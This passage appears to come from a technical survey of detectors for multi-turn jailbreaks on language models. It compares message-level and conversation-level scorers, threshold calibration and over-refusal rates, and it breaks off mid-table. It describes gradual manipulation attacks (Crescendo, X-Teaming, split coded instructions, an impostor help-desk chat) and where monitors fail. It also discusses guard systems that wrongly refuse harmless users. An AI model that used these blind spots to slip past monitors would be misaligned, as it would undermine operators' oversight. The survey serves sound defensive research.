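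Even if the formula caught every attack, precision would rise only to 7.7 percent. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 13 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09 percent, or one harmless conversation in 1,100. The 7.9 percent false-positive rate that Yan and colleagues report would mean a precision of about 1 percent if attacks were equally rare, although their harmless conversations were benign twins, and ordinary traffic may be easier to classify.

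This problem also occurs in computer security, where Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector, contrary to what people had thought. How much low precision matters depends on what an alarm leads to. Thirteen false alarms for every real one may be tolerable if each leads to a call-back to the number on record, but may not be if each locks a customer out.

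### A guarantee based on past attacks

Schirmer and colleagues start from harmless conversations to limit false alarms, while *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) starts from past attacks to limit misses. Its method works with any score that updates as a conversation goes on, whether the score comes from a formula or from a model that reads the history. The paper defines a turn as a user's message and the model's reply, and the system checks each reply before the user sees it. If the score passes the threshold, the system withholds the reply and ends the conversation.

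To set the threshold, the operator collects past attacks, marks the first harmful reply in each, and finds the highest risk score the attack reached up to and including that reply. If that peak is 0.62, any threshold up to 0.62 stops the attack in time, and any higher threshold misses it. Zhang and colleagues use low scores to mean danger, but the same reasoning applies with the scale reversed.

Suppose the operator has 99 past attacks and wants to stop 90 percent of future ones. The method picks the highest threshold that would have stopped at least 90 of the 99 in time, which is the tenth-lowest peak. If a new attack comes from the same source as the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The attack is missed only if its peak is among the ten lowest, which has a 10 in 100 chance.

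In general, if the threshold stops at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of *n* past attacks, it will stop a new attack in time with probability at least the target *γ*. The proof uses only the ranking, so it holds for any distribution of scores and any dependence between scores within a conversation. But it requires the operator to choose the scorer without using the attacks that set the threshold.

A useless scorer can also satisfy this guarantee. A system that ends every conversation before the first reply stops all attacks in time, and one that does this to a random 90 percent of conversations meets a 90 percent target. The theorem doesn't limit how many honest people get cut off. That number depends on how well the score separates attacks from ordinary conversations, and Zhang and colleagues measure the number separately. If more than a tenth of the past attacks look exactly like honest conversations,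 as attacks with a consistent pretext can, a 90 percent target requires a threshold low enough to stop honest conversations as well.

The method can also end every conversation when it has too few past attacks. With 15 past attacks and a target of 95 percent, it would have to stop 15.2 of the 15, which no threshold can do. A target of 99 percent needs at least 99 past attacks.

Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantee to several scorers. If the system ends a conversation as soon as any one of them would, the guarantee holds unchanged, because stopping earlier can only help. If it waits until all of them would, each needs a stricter setting. With two scorers and a 90 percent target, each must be set to stop 95 percent on its own.

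The guarantee is also an average over all attacks, so a system can meet a 90 percent target while missing every attack of one kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than a tenth of the total. An operator who cares about impostors in particular would have to collect past impostor cases and use them to set the threshold.

These results all depend on the assumption that future attacks resemble past ones. Formally, the attacks must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the past attacks and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. This condition applies to whole conversations, so the attacker can still adapt from one message to the next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who hires randomly chosen teams to attack a model. An attack by another team chosen the same way would satisfy the condition.

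Real attackers are not drawn in that way, because they invent new techniques, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In a test that calibrated on some attack strategies and then used others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Attackers whom the system stops can also change their wording and try again, so the attacks that arrive after it goes live will shift toward whatever scores low. Even if attackers learn nothing, the guarantee covers only one conversation at a time. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who opens seven conversations has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

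## Controlled comparisons of message scoring and conversation scoring

A combining formula uses only the turn scores. The cleanest way to test whether earlier messages help a scorer detect more is to run it on the same conversations with and without that history.

Comparing different products can't show whether scoring whole conversations works better than scoring single messages, because the products also differ in size, training data and the policy they enforce. Mishra and colleagues tested two guard models on human-written conversations. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.695 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. Both models can take earlier messages as input, so that ability doesn't explain the difference.

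Even with a single scorer, adding history may push all the scores up or down because the inputs are longer, so a threshold that suits single messages can be badly wrong for conversations. Comparing AUROC, or miss rates at the same false-positive rate, avoids this problem. The number of decisions can also change. A scorer has ten chances to raise an alarm if it rates ten messages separately, but only one if it rates the finished conversation.

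### Collecting the user's messages

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, kept the number of decisions the same. Their scorer, JDPI, starts from a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers. They train it so that texts with the same label, harmful or harmless, end up close together and texts with different labels end up far apart. They then sort each class into clusters and use the center of each cluster as a prototype. If a new text is at distance *h* from the nearest harmful prototype and *b* from the nearest harmless one, its score is

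exp(−*h*/*T*) / (exp(−*h*/*T*) + exp(−*b*/*T*)).

A text equally far from both prototypes scores 0.5, and the score rises as the text gets closer to the harmful prototype. The constant *T* sets how steeply the score rises.

The conversations come from a dataset that Tom Gibbs and colleagues released in 2024. Each attack exists both as one complete prompt and as a series of user messages. The attacks disguise words with a substitution code and spread their instructions over the series, so a single message may contain only part of the instructions. The test set has 568 attacks, 168 ordinary harmless conversations, and 160 conversations that contain harmful-sounding words but have a harmless purpose.

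Qiu and Li replayed these conversations one user message at a time, without replies. They scored either the newest message or all the user's messages so far, and applied the any-turn rule in both cases.

| JDPI's input | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Ordinary harmless conversations flagged | Harmless conversations with harmful words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest message | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% | 28.6% | 75.0% |
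| All messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0% | 45.0% |

Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms, which fell from 168 to 72, while missed attacks fell from 36 to 24. Conversation history mainly helped clear harmless conversations in which some message looked suspicious by itself. This is a little surprising, since the usual argument for history is that it helps catch attacks.

Part of the gain may come from the form of the input. Qiu and Li selected the detector and its threshold using complete prompts. A single fragment doesn't look much like a complete prompt, but the collected messages look more like one as the conversation goes on. If this explains part of the gain, a scorer built for fragments would improve less when given the conversation history, but Qiu and Li didn't test this.

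The result also depends on the stage of training. After the first phase, when the threshold was 0.25, JDPI flagged all 896 conversations with or without history. In each of the five later rounds, history raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate, but it raised the miss rate in two of them. The figures in the table are from the last round.

Qiu and Li also ran an ordinary classifier on the same encoder. At five of the six stages, it flagged every conversation in both conditions. At the remaining stage, history cut its false-positive rate from 80.5 to 30.5 percent. History may have improved the classifier's scores at the other five stages too, but the false-positive rate would not show this because every conversation crossed the threshold.

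### One long input or many short ones

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents BAGEL, a detector made up of nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single prompts. For each input, BAGEL averages the scores of some or all of the classifiers. Hassan and colleagues tested it on 2,400 conversations from three datasets, giving it either the whole conversation as one text or each turn separately under the any-turn rule. They ran the same comparison on OpenAI's moderation tool and on ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google. They don't specify whether a turn includes the model's reply, but one of the datasets, a collection of human-written jailbreaks called MHJ, provides only the user's messages.

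Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column of the table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the detector does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Input | F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Whole conversation | 0.660 | 10.6% | 74.8% | 0.57 |
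| | Turn by turn | 0.648 | 5.4% | 89.4% | 0.53 |
| BAGEL, all nine | Whole conversation | 0.704 | 15.5% | 50.8% | 0.67 |
| | Turn by turn | 0.664 | 18.0% | 59.7% | 0.61 |
| OpenAI moderation | Whole conversation | 0.192 | 88.6% | 6.2% | 0.53 |
| | Turn by turn | 0.375 | 70.9% | 23.9% | 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma | Whole conversation | 0.258 | 83.5% | 10.0% | 0.53 |
| | Turn by turn | 0.312 | 77.5% | 19.6% | 0.51 |

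With all nine classifiers, BAGEL produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives when it received the whole conversation, although none of the nine had been trained on conversations. The other two detectors had higher F1 scores with turn-by-turn scoring, and the score for OpenAI's tool nearly doubled. But turn-by-turn scoring raised that tool's recall and false-positive rate by 17.7 percentage points each, roughly the effect of flagging about another fifth of the conversations at random. ShieldGemma's false-positive rate rose more than its recall.

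F1 can mislead in this way because it doesn't count the harmless conversations that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of conversations that are harmful. The published rates imply that this share was about 48 percent, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.48 / 1.48, or about 0.65. BAGEL with five classifiers had a turn-by-turn F1 of 0.648, which is no better than flagging everything.

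ToxicDetector, which Hassan and colleagues ran only on whole conversations, had almost the same F1, 0.647, but it caught 51 percent of the attacks while flagging only 6.7 percent of the harmless conversations. F1 becomes more misleading when harmful examples are more common. About four fifths of the single prompts in the same paper are malicious, and Hassan and colleagues calculate that flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.886.

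The comparison is less controlled than Qiu and Li's because it changes the number of decisions as well as the input. Turn-by-turn scoring usually flags more conversations, both deceptive and benign, probably in large part because it has more chances to raise an alarm.

BAGEL's classifiers also accept at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words of English, so Hassan and colleagues cut longer conversations to fit. Cutting the end would remove the closing messages, where a gradual attacker usually makes the real request, and cutting the beginning could remove an early false premise. The cuts may have made BAGEL miss attacks that the full history would have exposed, but they may also have prevented some false alarms by removing text that would have triggered them. Turn-by-turn scoring avoids this problem unless a single turn exceeds the limit.

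### Llama Guard 3 with and without history

The experiments with Conf-Guard, the system with a guarantee based on past attacks, control for both the threshold and the number of decisions. Zhang and colleagues ran the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 on each turn, with or without the previous turns, and set the threshold for each setup so that it refused 5 percent of harmless conversations.

Zhang and colleagues generated most of the conversations by having one language model attack another, using 13 known strategies. The target either behaved normally or was instructed to comply in the last turn of an attack. The compliant target makes it easier to measure the guard, because many attacks on a normal target fail even without the guard. For the human-written set, they took the attackers' messages from MHJ, had a Gemini model write the replies, and used harmless conversations from WildChat.

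The table gives the share of attacks that Llama Guard 3 let through. In the middle two columns, the guard checked each reply before the user received it. In the last two, it checked only the user's message, before any reply existed. An attack in those columns counts as let through if the first malicious message got an answer.

| Test set | Reply check, no history | Reply check, with history | Message check, no history | Message check, with history |
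|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, compliant | 47.6% | 73.1% | 59.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT, compliant | 28.4% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemini, normal | 22.6% | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT, normal | 22.1% | 42.8% | 66.3% | 86.5% |
| Human-written, compliant | 68.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| Human-written, normal | 40.7% | 37.2% | 79.1% | 76.7% |

History made the guard much worse on all four simulated sets. In the first row, it let through 152 of 208 attacks with history and 99 without. On the human-written sets, which contain only 89 and 86 attacks, the differences are one to three conversations. A moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected in sets that small.

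Conversation history may also add little to the detection of the simulated attacks, at least when the guard checks replies. WildGuard, a classifier that rates each turn by itself, missed only 13.0 percent of the attacks on the compliant Gemini target and 3.8 percent of those on the compliant GPT target, so most of the harmful replies must have been recognizable without the earlier turns.

The human-written attacks were harder for most detectors. With compliant targets and reply checks, WildGuard let through 62.9 percent of them. HarmBench's classifier let through 87.6 percent, compared with under 20 percent on both simulated sets, and Qwen3Guard let through 56.2 percent, compared with 21.2 and 9.6 percent. Conf-Guard, which usually adds a measure of how unusual the newest turn is, let through 47.2 percent, compared with 12.5 and 3.4 percent. The exception was Llama Guard 3 with history, which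 did slightly worse on the simulated Gemini set than on the human-written one. With normal targets, two of the seven detectors let through fewer human-written attacks than simulated ones.

The attacks themselves may not account for all of this. The harmless conversations are real in the human-written set but simulated in the other sets. If real conversations score higher than simulated ones, the threshold has to be higher to keep false refusals at 5 percent, and more attacks get through even if they are no subtler than those in the other sets.

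### Gradient-based detection in dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of the harmless conversations can be. The experiment used GradSafe, an existing method for scoring single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the opening of a compliant reply and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches a reference direction computed from known harmful prompts.

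The method scored each of the 537 attacks in MHJ by taking up to three consecutive user messages at a time and keeping the highest score. The AUROC for separating these attacks from 183 harmless machine-written conversations was 0.98, but it fell to 0.76 when the comparison was with 2,000 real WildChat conversations that had a similar number of user messages to the attacks. A threshold that flagged 8.7 percent of the machine-written conversations flagged 90.9 percent of the real ones. The attacks were the same in both tests, so only the comparison conversations differed. Some of the gap may come from length, since most of the machine-written conversations contained only two user messages.

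Sheta and colleagues then varied how many user messages the scorer received at once. They also tested 149 successful attacks from Crescendo, an automated form of gradual manipulation. The table gives the AUROC against WildChat for scorers built on two language models.

| User messages per input | Llama 3.1, human-written attacks | Llama 3.1, Crescendo attacks | Qwen2.5, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
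| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Full history, scored once | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama 3.1, scoring messages one at a time worked best overall and for each of the six attack tactics with enough examples to compare. It also did better in conversations with at least seven user messages, with an AUROC of 0.86 versus 0.74 for scoring the full history. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, scoring single messages detected 51 percent of all the human-written attacks, and scoring the full history detected 32 percent.

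On Qwen2.5, scoring single messages instead works better than scoring the full history, but both methods are weak there and the difference has little practical value. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, scoring single messages caught 14.5 percent of attacks, while scoring the full history caught 9.7 percent, slightly fewer than random flagging would.

The Crescendo attacks scored at or below chance, which means their user messages often looked less suspicious than ordinary conversation. Sheta and colleagues explain that the attacker asks polite, formal questions and the harmful content usually appears in the target's replies. Their scorer never receives the replies, so adding user messages only adds more harmless-looking text.

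### Why more context can hurt

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline on Llama 3.1 to dilution, meaning that one suspicious message among several harmless ones has less influence on the combined gradient. The steady fall from one message to seven fits this explanation, but the remedies they tried do not support a simple version of it, in which harmless text only adds noise. If that were so, estimating the gradient directions typical of harmless conversations and removing them from the scores should have helped. Doing this lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70 in a trial with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations.

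There is better evidence for dilution in a different kind of scorer, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over all tokens did better on long inputs, as expected if dilution were the cause. But to work well across different kinds of input, probes needed varied training data as well as the new design.

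Context length may not be the main problem for guard models such as Llama Guard. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests and checked whether five guard models changed their verdicts. Adding five passages changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on average, and 72 percent of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the effect, and further passages usually made little difference. Encyclopedia text isn't conversation history, but the experiment shows that harmless context doesn't have to be very long to cause errors in a guard model.

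Another possible cause is that many scorers are trained on single messages and then used on conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested this on a related problem, detecting when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. For three of four language models, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations, while probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93. Scorers trained on whole conversations, such as the one in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, avoid this mismatch.

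Training on single messages doesn't always make classifiers do worse with conversation history. BAGEL's classifiers were trained only on single prompts and still did better with whole conversations. When Sheta and colleagues rebuilt their reference direction from multi-turn attacks, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75, but that trial used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so it is weak evidence either way. None of these experiments tested why Llama Guard 3 did worse with history, so dilution and training are both still hypotheses for that result.

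### When to include the history

Whether conversation history helps a scorer probably depends most on where the evidence is. History helped JDPI on attacks that spread coded instructions over several user messages, where a fragment could be hard to judge alone. Earlier turns add little when one message or reply is already recognizably harmful, and they may hide the harm. If the evidence is in the target's replies, a longer record of the user's messages won't contain it. An operator worried about gradual manipulation should therefore test a scorer that receives both sides of the conversation before concluding that history doesn't help.

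A scorer that receives the conversation history may not connect the messages, even when the evidence lies in their combination, as in the help-desk chat. The results for Llama Guard 3 and GradSafe show that a scorer can accept a longer input but perform worse on it. Whether message scoring or conversation scoring worked better depended on the model and the attacks, so an operator has to compare both on conversations like those the scorer will monitor and use real harmless conversations to set the thresholds.

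An operator can also use both message scoring and conversation scoring, and raise an alarm if either flags an attack. Limiting each to a 2.5 percent false-positive rate keeps the combined rate at or below 5 percent. Each then misses more attacks on its own than it would at 5 percent, so the combination is worthwhile only if the two catch sufficiently different attacks.

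## Experiments on scorers built to read whole conversations

Most of the scorers compared so far were trained on single messages and only later applied to conversations. Several groups have instead built scorers for whole conversations, which differ mainly in what information they carry from one turn to the next.

In some experiments, the scorer rates recorded conversations, which gives a miss rate and a false-positive rate. In the others, an automated attacker talks to a model with the defense in place, and the researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful content out of the model. An attempt can fail because the scorer stopped it or because the model refused on its own, so the attack success rate doesn't measure how often the scorer misses an attack.

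### A running state

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built a scorer with a memory of fixed size. A small encoder turns each user message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. A recurrent network then combines the embedding with its memory of the conversation so far. Each number *h* in the memory changes according to

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*) × *h*(*t* − 1) + *z* × *c*,

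where *c* is a new value computed from the latest message and the old memory, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that the network overwrites. It computes *z* afresh at every message, so it can learn to hold on to a suspicious request through several lines of small talk. A classifier then receives the memory together with the latest message's own embedding, and outputs the probability that the conversation is harmful.

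In the help-desk chat, the memory could store the change of phone at the third message and still hold it at the sixth. But the network can't reread the text, so it can't recover anything the memory has overwritten. Some scam detectors carry a written summary forward instead. The encoder also receives only the user's messages, so the scorer would have no record of whether the desk had changed the number.

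The big advantage of a fixed-size memory is speed, because the work per message doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds a turn on a modest graphics processor and about half a second without one. Granite Guardian, an open safety model from IBM, took 125 milliseconds on a faster processor.

The test set has 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84, while Granite Guardian and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small open detector from Meta, both reached 0.67. DeepContext flagged about 3.5 percent of the harmless conversations and Granite Guardian about 3.1 percent, as calculated from the published precision and recall. At these similar false-positive rates, DeepContext missed 17 percent of the attacks, compared with 43 percent for Granite Guardian.

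Albrethsen and colleagues credit the memory for this, but they report no test of the same encoder without the recurrent network. DeepContext also led on the single prompts of JailbreakBench, where there is no history to remember, with an F1 of 0.98 compared with 0.78 for Granite Guardian and 0.59 for Llama Prompt Guard 2. So the encoder and its training data, 437,058 conversations, probably explain part of the advantage on longer conversations too. A third of the test attacks come from datasets that also supplied training conversations, although no conversation appears in both the training and test sets.

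Conversation length may also have helped. The attacks have a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4, and a network that updates its memory at every turn could easily learn to count turns.

DeepContext detected attacks after 4.24 turns on average. Qwen3Guard averaged 3.12 turns but detected only 36 percent of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues suspect that these were mostly the obvious ones. A scorer that catches only obvious attacks will look fast, so detection times are comparable only on attacks that both scorers detect.

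The same experiments add to the evidence that general guard models handle long histories badly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with only the last five turns. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.58 and 0.65. Granite Guardian scored slightly higher with the shorter window, and Qwen3Guard scored the same with both.

### Attention over turns

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, encodes each turn (one message from either side) separately instead of blending the turns into one memory. It encodes up to 256 tokens per turn and produces a summary embedding for the turn and an embedding for each token. A second network then compares the turn summaries, taking into account the order of the turns and who wrote each one. It can also use the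 token embeddings from any turn. The detector outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Encoding turns separately saves a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so encoding 24 turns of 256 tokens together requires 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons per layer. Encoding the turns one by one requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively little computation.

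The developers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It missed 7.9 percent of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8 percent of the harmless conversations, for an F1 of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed, missed 21.7 percent and flagged 5.8 percent. However, more than half of the test attacks are machine-generated conversations of the same types as in the training data. The developers removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with a training conversation, but their detector, unlike Claude, had still been trained on these types of attack.

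A more informative comparison keeps the encoder and the training data and changes only how the detector combines the turns.

| How the detector combines turns | AUROC | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares turns and looks up words | 0.987 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Only compares turns | 0.980 | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| Only looks up words | 0.967 | 21.7% | 3.0% |
| Averages the turn summaries | 0.960 | 24.4% | 4.6% |

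Averaging ignores the order of the turns and how they relate, and it misses three times as many attacks as the learned combination. This is good evidence that the learned combination works better, though some of the gain may come from finding a single bad turn. In 729 of the test attacks, the developers inserted one adversarial message into an otherwise harmless conversation, and averaging dilutes that message's effect on the score. Testing a version that kept only the most suspicious turn would have helped show how much of the gain came from finding that turn and how much from using the order of the turns and how they relate.

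Despite its title, the paper reports only overall figures, with no separate results for long conversations. The test set includes conversations of up to 102 turns, and the developers added long harmless ones so that attacks couldn't be identified by length alone. The detector also discards everything before the last 24 messages, 12 from each side. By the end of a 40-message conversation, its input would no longer include a false identity claimed in the first message.

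The experiments also leave early detection untested, because they score only whole conversations. The detector was trained on whole conversations too, so its scores for unfinished ones could behave quite differently.

### Separate judgments combined by a formula

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model for three judgments, without any training. The model rates the user's current message from 1 to 5, labels the history safe or unsafe, and decides whether the latest reply may help someone do harm. It judges the reply only in some cases, such as when the current message has a medium rating, and only after the user has received the reply.

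The judgments go into a fixed formula, which differs from the ones that combine turn scores because one of its inputs comes from reading the history:

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(*αH*² + *βP*²).

*R* is the rating of the current message. *H* equals a constant *γ* if the model labeled the history unsafe at the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. *P* is defined the same way for the previous reply. If *F* has not fallen over the last three turns, the system adds a penalty *δ*. It replies normally up to a score of 2.0, replies under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses every later message.

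Suppose an AI agent runs the invented help desk. The ratings below are also invented, and the constants are illustrative, with *α* and *β* set to 0.5, *γ* to 2 and *δ* to 0.4.

| Message | *R* | Concern from the previous turn | *F* | With penalty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Says she is a new employee | 1 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | Normal reply |
| 2. Gives a name and staff number | 1 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | Normal reply |
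| 3. Asks how to update her phone number | 1 | None | 1.0 | 1.4 | Normal reply |
| 4. Says her manager is away and training starts at two | 2 | None | 2.0 | 2.4 | Constrained reply |
| 5. Asks to add the number before the form arrives | 3 | Unsafe history | 3.7 | 4.1 | Refusal |
| 6. Asks for a login code | | | | | Automatic refusal |

At the fifth message, *R* is 3, so the history counts at half strength and adds 0.5 × √(0.5 × 2²), or about 0.7. That is enough for a refusal, so the number on file does not change.

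The result depends on when the model labels the history unsafe. If it did so one turn later, the fifth message would score 3.4 with the penalty, and the agent might add the number. Both concerns would then count in full toward the score of the sixth message, a routine request with an *R* of 1, but that score would again be 3.4, and the agent could send the code.

Some properties of the formula hold for any choice of constants. *F* is never lower than *R*, so a message rated 4 or 5 always leads to a refusal, however innocent the conversation before it. History can therefore only raise suspicion, whereas in Qiu and Li's experiment it helped mostly by clearing harmless conversations. The penalty also applies when the score stays level, as at the third message. Someone whose questions on a sensitive subject all get a 2 would therefore receive constrained replies from the third turn onward.

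The system works well against automated attackers. In X-Teaming, several language models plan an attack together and adapt it during the conversation. The system cut X-Teaming's success rate from 100 to 4.0 percent against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7 to 1.6 percent against Llama 3 8B. On Llama, success rose to 25 percent when Ma and colleagues removed the rating of the current message, to 26 percent without the history judgment and to 17 percent without the reply judgment, so all three contribute. Shuffling the history had little effect, raising another attack's success rate only from 0.7 to 1.3 percent on Qwen and from 0.8 to 1.2 percent on Llama.

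The refusals also came early. For X-Teaming, 74 percent of the first refusals on Qwen and 91 percent on Llama came within two turns.

The system's effect on harmless users is less clear. Ma and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound risky, and refusals rose from 9.6 to 12.4 percent on Qwen and from 16.0 to 18.8 percent on Llama. They trace most of the false refusals to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. But XSTest consists of single questions, so it doesn't show how permanent refusal affects longer conversations, where every turn could trigger a false refusal that the user can't undo by explaining.

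Judging each turn takes about 15 seconds on Qwen and 22 on Llama, longer than most people would wait for a chat reply. Most of that time goes to reading the conversation history.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes systems like this for reducing a conversation to a single score. Its own system runs four separate checks, three before the reply and one after, and blocks if any of them flags a problem. Passing one check can't cancel a flag from another, but the false alarms from all four add up.

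### Weighing a harmless and a harmful reading

*TRACE* uses one model to both judge and reply, and trains it to write out an assessment before every answer. A separate scorer could use the same procedure.

The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types such as claims of authority, emotional pressure and splitting up a task, and cites the turns where they occur. It then makes the strongest case that the user is harmless and the strongest case that the user is manipulating it, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, gives general help without operational detail at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

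The two plausibility scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. When the supposed new employee asks the desk to skip the form, the harmless reading might get a 7, since people do get locked out before their first training session. The harmful reading might get a 6, since nobody has checked her identity and the person who could is away. Two high scores indicate real evidence for both readings, while two low scores indicate little evidence for either. A single probability of about one half would hide that difference. A risk score of 3 would suit the help-desk case, and the agent would explain other ways to prove her identity without changing the number.

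The developers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. They then used reinforcement learning that penalized rating the risk one step too low more than rating it one step too high.

With TRACE, the average success rate of seven automated attacks fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent. Two of the attacks were absent from the training data, and their success rates fell from 80.8 to 20.0 percent and from 48.3 to 19.2 percent. The model still answered 93.3 percent of harmless questions on sensitive topics, about the same as before. STAIR, another defense that reasons before answering, let 31.4 percent of the attacks succeed and answered only 53.1 percent of the harmless questions. TRACE stands out for avoiding needless refusals, though these questions, like those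 in XSTest, are mostly asked outside a conversation.

The paper also reports that the model found signs of manipulation in 4 percent of attacks at the first turn and 85 percent at the seventh, but almost never in harmless conversations. Part of that rise may be a selection effect, because some attacks stop as soon as they succeed, and those still running at the seventh turn are disproportionately ones the model had already recognized.

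The assessment averages 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 in attacks, and the model has to write it before the user sees any of the answer. The developers acknowledge that an attacker who knows the format might also try to plant text that alters the assessment.

An earlier system, STREAM, does the reasoning in a separate small language model placed between the user and the assistant. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*. STREAM reasons about the conversation and, if it finds a risk, adds a warning to the user's latest message. This works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, but the assistant can ignore the warning.

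STREAM was trained on 2,177 conversations in which people had labeled each turn for harmful intent and severity. The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they could recognize an innocent-looking opening as the first step of an attack. In live use, a scorer trained on these labels may rate openings as risky even though honest users write them too.

With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, STREAM reduced Crescendo's success rate from 88 to 18 percent. It reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful topic through people and things connected with it, from 62 to 14 percent, but that of X-Teaming only from 100 to 90 percent. The average fell from 83.3 to 40.7 percent, which the paper headlines as a 51.2 percent relative reduction. The same small model without training on the labeled conversations reduced the average only to 79.3 percent, so most of the reduction came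 from that training.

Kuo and colleagues call the effect on GPT-4.1's abilities negligible, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 91.3 to 87.2 percent. The most likely explanation is that STREAM gave unnecessary warnings on ordinary exam questions. Kuo and colleagues don't report how often STREAM warns about harmless conversations, but the four-point drop suggests that it does so fairly often.

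### Checking the reply before sending it

The same questions can be harmless or harmful depending on how the assistant answers. A user who asks a series of chemistry questions learns little from textbook generalities, but a detailed procedure in the last reply could complete a dangerous recipe. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore check each reply before the user receives it. Their scorer, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the newest message and the unsent reply, and either passes the reply or blocks it and ends the conversation.

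It looks for the "closure turn". For a harmful goal *g*, this is the first turn at which the conversation, including the unsent reply, contains enough information for a capable person to carry out *g*. Blocking before this turn may cut off a legitimate user, and blocking after it is useless. In the help-desk chat, the closure turn is the sixth, because the reply would contain the login code.

Training such a scorer requires conversations with a known closure turn, so Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset. An automated attacker starts with a harmful goal in chemistry or cybersecurity and tries several questions at each step. It drops lines of questioning that lead to refusals and continues those that make progress. After each reply, an evaluator checks whether the information gathered so far is enough to achieve the goal. When it is, the search stops, and the path from the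 first question to that reply becomes an attack conversation that ends at the closure turn.

The harmless conversations start from requests that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones but have a safe purpose. The same automated questioner pursues both kinds of request over several turns, so the scorer can't identify attacks by the questioner's style. The dataset has 16,000 conversations, 20 from each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. The test conversations come from requests that the scorer never saw in training, but there are only about 60 of each kind.

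TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning with separate penalties for blocking too early, missing the closure turn and blocking a harmless user. The table shows results on the test conversations, including those for the same model trained with two other methods.

| Scorer | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the closure turn |
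|---|---|---|---|---|
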